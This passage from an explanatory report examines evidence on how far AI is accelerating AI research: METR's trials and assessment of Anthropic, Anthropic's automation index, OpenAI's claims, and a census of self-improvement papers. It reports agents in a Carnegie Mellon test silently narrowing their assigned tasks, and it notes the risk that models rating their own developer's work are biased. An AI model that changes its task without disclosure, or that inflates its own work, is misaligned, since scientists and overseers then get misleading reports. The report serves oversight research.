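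METR used a related contest, in which the aim is to train a small model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric …*, each agent could spend up to $10,000. METR's checks showed that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did speed up the training, by about 1 and 1.5 per cent. METR's very uncertain estimate is that people spend roughly $2,500 on each further 1 per cent, so human researchers were still better value at that budget.

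METR (2026) warns that reports of AI contributions to research are biased towards successes. Prime Intellect's comparison avoids part of this problem because it includes models that achieved little. But its ranking shows each model's best run, so it better reflects what a model can achieve in several attempts than what a user should expect from one.

### Choosing a question

In all these tests, people chose the problem. An agent that took over research completely would also have to decide what to work on, and a judge that evaluates answers well may not be good at choosing questions. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues divide setting a research direction into two problems. The first is choosing what deserves evaluation, and the second is verifying the results, where better proof checkers, tests and judges can help.

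A judge can check a finished answer against a log, a test or a scientist's conditions, but it can't check the choice of a question this way, because that choice comes before there are any results. The choice depends on how likely each project is to succeed and how much its success would matter. Suppose one project has an 80 per cent chance of a result worth 1 point, and another has a 10 per cent chance of a result worth 20. Their expected values are 0.8 and 2, so the second is the better choice, even though it will fail nine times out of ten. A judge that saw only the finished work would usually prefer the first.

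A developer also learns only how the chosen project turned out, not how the rejected ones would have. One project's success or failure doesn't prove whether the choice was good. Testing the ability to choose projects therefore requires many choices and some information about the alternatives, which can take months or years to collect.

The existing tests offer some indirect evidence, because agents sometimes replaced the question they were given. The TabPFN agent was asked to design a detector and ended up arguing that no such detector could exist. Inc. Russia reports 21 cases in the Carnegie Mellon test in which an agent narrowed its task without saying so. About half of the 15 problems in that test were exploratory, so the agents working on them also had to decide which experiment would settle the question. Human researchers narrow their projects too, and this can be sensible when the original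 aim proves impossible. But when an agent doesn't disclose the change, the reader gets an answer to an easier question than the one the scientist asked.

The shadow evaluations suggest that the agents were much better at coming up with ideas than at deciding how much evidence to gather before dropping one. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and interesting, but the agents' choices became less ambitious with each rejection.

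How much this weakness would slow AI development depends on how much of the work is open-ended. AI as Normal Technology explains why using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If agents did half of a project 100 times faster and the other half at the old speed, the whole project would finish only about twice as fast. If the open-ended part were only 5 per cent of the work, it would finish about 17 times as fast. Some improvements, such as making training more efficient, consist largely of work that can be scored by a fixed measure, and agents already get much stronger results on such work. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development it makes up.

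## How developers and authors measure their own systems' improvement

Outsiders can test a finished model, but only its developer can see how much of the development work another model did and how much time that saved. Most evidence on these questions therefore comes from the people doing the work, who know it best but may gain from a particular answer. They can also misjudge the effect of AI when they have nothing to gain.

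### What 16 programmers believed

In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools on each of 246 real tasks, so the programmers could not make the tools look good by saving them for easy jobs. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with AI.

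The trial used AI tools from early 2025, so it no longer shows that AI slows programmers down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions newer data on how AI speeds up developers. In METR's follow-up, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, though both margins of error included no effect. METR thought these estimates probably understated the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to do some tasks without AI and kept them out of the trial. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a programmer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25 per cent, but if the programmer withholds the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will find no saving.

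In the first trial, the programmers got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had just done the work themselves. Better tools do not remove this problem, so a staff survey alone is weak evidence of a speed-up.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the work of AI research and development AI does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on Epoch AI's scale. The scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works without any human involvement. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that at level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of the task from a general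 instruction while a person supervises.

Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. By August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and no area had reached level 5. At least 64 per cent was therefore at level 3, just below the level that counts as Claude leading. If a slightly more generous rater had moved a quarter of that work up a level, the headline figure would have been 42 per cent instead of 26.

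Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. The experiments on self-preference concerned the quality of an answer, not who had done most of the work, so their results may not apply to these ratings. People could check the models' ratings by rating a random sample of the same records. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such metrics.

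Even if every rating were correct, the index would not measure speed. For example, if people led 100 jobs and Claude then took on 35 small extra jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude would lead 26 per cent of the work in an index that counted every job equally, although people would still lead 100 jobs.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking several other quantities, including the share of R&D spending that goes to capital instead of labour. This share is harder to inflate than a rating because it comes from a company's accounts. But it could also rise because chips became more expensive, so it would need careful interpretation too.

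### Eight times the code, less than twice the speed

Anthropic has published other figures that seem hard to reconcile. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. In a March poll of 130 research staff, summarised by gentic.news, the median respondent estimated producing about four times their usual output with the model Mythos Preview. Yet in its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

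| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | more than 80% | May 2026 |
| Code per engineer, against 2021–2025 | 8 times | second quarter of 2026 |
| Output as research staff perceived it | about 4 times | March 2026 |
| R&D work led by Claude | 26% | August 2026 |
| Research speed, against working without AI | less than 2 times | August 2026 |

All of these can be true because they measure different things. The first row shows who wrote the code, and would be the same even if the work had not sped up. The amount of code matters more, but people still have to read it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck. If coding took 40 per cent of a project's time and became eight times faster, the whole project would take 65 per cent of its former time, making it about one and a half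 times as fast.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the research speed-up from the amount of code written, and notes that colleagues disagree with his assumptions. A discussion of his model shows why this inference is difficult. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, they could finish only twice as many projects, and so write only twice as much code. They could write eight times as much only if coding had previously taken at least seven eighths of their time.

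If it took less, engineers must now be using more code per project. Some of the extra code may test ideas that were previously impractical to try, and some may be worth very little, but the total does not distinguish between them.

METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and it cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Small samples are a serious limitation. In the survey for Mythos Preview's system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model), four of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. That is 22 per cent, but the plausible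 range for a sample this small is about 9 to 45 per cent.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the whole company worked 12 times as fast, it would make as much progress each month as it previously made in a year, far more than any other measurement suggests.

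### METR's look at the internal data

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the question with much better access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, received data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

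The estimate also depends on which models it includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi traces it from at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card. METR's figure was higher because it added results from new internal models that the public could not see.

METR attributed about 80 per cent of the 1.9-fold acceleration to the use of AI, and stressed that this number was very uncertain. If it is right, AI supplied 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace would have been 1.18 without it. AI would then have multiplied the pace of research by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6, rather than by 1.9.

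That does not fully vindicate Anthropic's August account. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also read a private version of the risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A company about to sell shares might be expected to exaggerate, but Anthropic also has a reason to keep the number low. Its safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had probably crossed it already.

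The assessment is limited as evidence for outsiders because Anthropic, which could redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

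METR is an outside judge and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, but they give it access and free use of their models. The company being evaluated here also supplied most of the measurements. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

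### OpenAI's claims

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had, by its own measurements, reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to complete. People still direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

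OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and judged whether it had met it. The definition is modest enough that meeting it is plausible, since agents already do well on research tasks with a fixed measure of success. But a success that needed a person's help is not evidence of what the system would have done alone. The company's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be much harder to assess in this way, because more of the work will be choosing what to do.

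OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should report how well their models predict text held out of training, which requires no rater. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37 per cent to 40 per cent, and then to about 45 per cent or more.

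When a model is scored on how well it predicts the next word of an existing text, neither a persuasive answer nor a lenient judge can change the score, because the next word is a matter of fact. However, thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training after the text-prediction stage, which this measure does not cover, so a loop that used the measure as its development signal would have missed most of that progress.

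Comparing different companies' models is even harder because the models split text into tokens differently. OpenAI also acknowledges that it has little held-out data, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's published curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

### Estimates from public work

Outsiders can study a company's speed directly when some of its work is public. Mantell and Stewart describe how Epoch AI analysed the contributions of 41 core programmers to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Epoch AI used models as judges to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need for each accepted change without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates for a single contributor's changes in a day added up to more than 24 hours on 8 per cent of contributor-days, up from 2 per cent a year earlier.

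The threshold is a good choice because nobody can do more than 24 hours of unaided work in a day. If the estimates are right, the programmer either had help from AI or other people on those days or had started the work earlier. The model judge is the weak point. If it estimates effort partly from the length of a change, and programmers using AI submit longer code, the figure will rise even if they do no more useful work. Having engineers estimate the effort behind a sample of the changes would test this. Even then, the result would cover only the busiest days in one project and would not measure the speed of OpenAI's research.

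METR has proposed measuring AI agents by their expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become better value than an agent working on the same problem. Agents tend to find the easy gains quickly and then stall, while human progress costs more at first but continues.

METR tried the measure on its model-training contest, where it estimates that each 1 per cent gain costs $2,500 in human work. If an agent gains 0.8 per cent for its first $1,000, reaches 1.1 per cent at $2,750 and then stops improving, its expenditure horizon is $2,750, because people would also have gained 1.1 per cent for that amount. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

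The horizons METR measured ranged from zero to about $3,000, far less than people had already invested in the problem. METR judged only about 70 per cent of the best models' changes good enough for the project's maintainer to accept. The estimate of human effort is rough because it rests on interviews with two contributors, who suggested about 16 hours of work per 1 per cent improvement, and on a similar estimate from a model judge. The measure also covers only agents working alone, while METR found that AI at Anthropic mostly assists people.

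### A census of published studies

Researchers who publish self-improving systems also assess their own work, and usually describe how. Chen, Zhu and Zheng, who worked out why a claim of a better improver needs a swap test, counted how often authors provide such evidence. They searched the preprint server arXiv for papers posted by 17 October 2026 that mentioned recursive self-improvement in the title or abstract. Of the 173 records, 114 described a working loop and an experiment, and 90 of those called their own system recursive self-improvement.

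Of the 90 studies, 81 tested the result on something beyond the development tasks, but only 54 (60 per cent) clearly used tasks that had not been used to select changes, versions or settings. Eleven studies reported the version that had scored best on the same benchmark used for evaluation, so the choice of headline result depended partly on luck.

Twenty studies (22 per cent) ran the whole loop at least twice and audited the outcomes. Most of the others reported a single run or did not state how many they did. A single run can show that a loop produced a better system once, but not that it would do so again. Only 33 studies compared their loop with an alternative that had the same budget, so the gains in the others might come only from extra computing.

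Half of the studies, 45 in all, claimed that gains built up from round to round. Only seven of these reported both a development score and an audited score for the same rounds, which would let a reader see where the two differ. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a robotics study with such a gap, in which changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests while the robot never completed the task.

The evidence was thinnest for the claim that distinguishes recursive self-improvement from ordinary improvement, which is that the system has become better at making improvements. Of the 26 studies that made this claim, 23 included a related comparison. The results favoured the authors' system in 22 of them and were mixed in the other. Only four studies, including MetaRSI, ran a swap test with equal budgets, and the study with mixed results was one of the four. With so few cases this may be chance, but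 it is what one would expect if stricter tests were harder to pass.

Some authors are careful when they report their own systems' improvement. The paper on AIDE², a self-improving research agent, calls its comparison of improvers inconclusive, and the Frontis-MA1 paper says that its system does not yet achieve recursive self-improvement.

Searching for a phrase misses systems described in other words, and more than half of the 173 records had appeared since 1 September, when the topic was fashionable. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore applied the same questions to 20 established works. All but one had tested on at least partly held-out tasks, but only a quarter had audited reruns, and only one of the eight that claimed a better improver had run a matched swap test. The counts also treat a check as missing if authors ran it but did not report it.

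The census's own judge is also a problem. A language model read each paper and proposed the first answers, and people reviewed only part of its work. One person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which answer came from the model. The reader sided with the person 174 times. The table gives the results for the 29 sampled studies that stayed in the census.

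| What the study does | Model's first reading | After human review |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on tasks unused for selection | 66% | 41% |
| Bases its headline result at least partly on the development signal | 28% | 45% |
| Presents a wider scope than it tested | 17% | 55% |
| Audits two or more reruns | 17% | 14% |
| Includes a control with useless feedback or random choices | 7% | 28% |

The model gave too much credit for independent testing and overlooked most of the exaggerated claims, though it was too strict on the last row, where it missed most of the controls. Chen, Zhu and Zheng revised their instructions and recoded the affected questions for all the studies, but no person checked each new answer. By the reviewed figures, 45 per cent of the sampled studies that called their own system recursive self-improvement tested it on unused tasks, and 14 per cent had audited reruns. The census's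 60 per cent is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.
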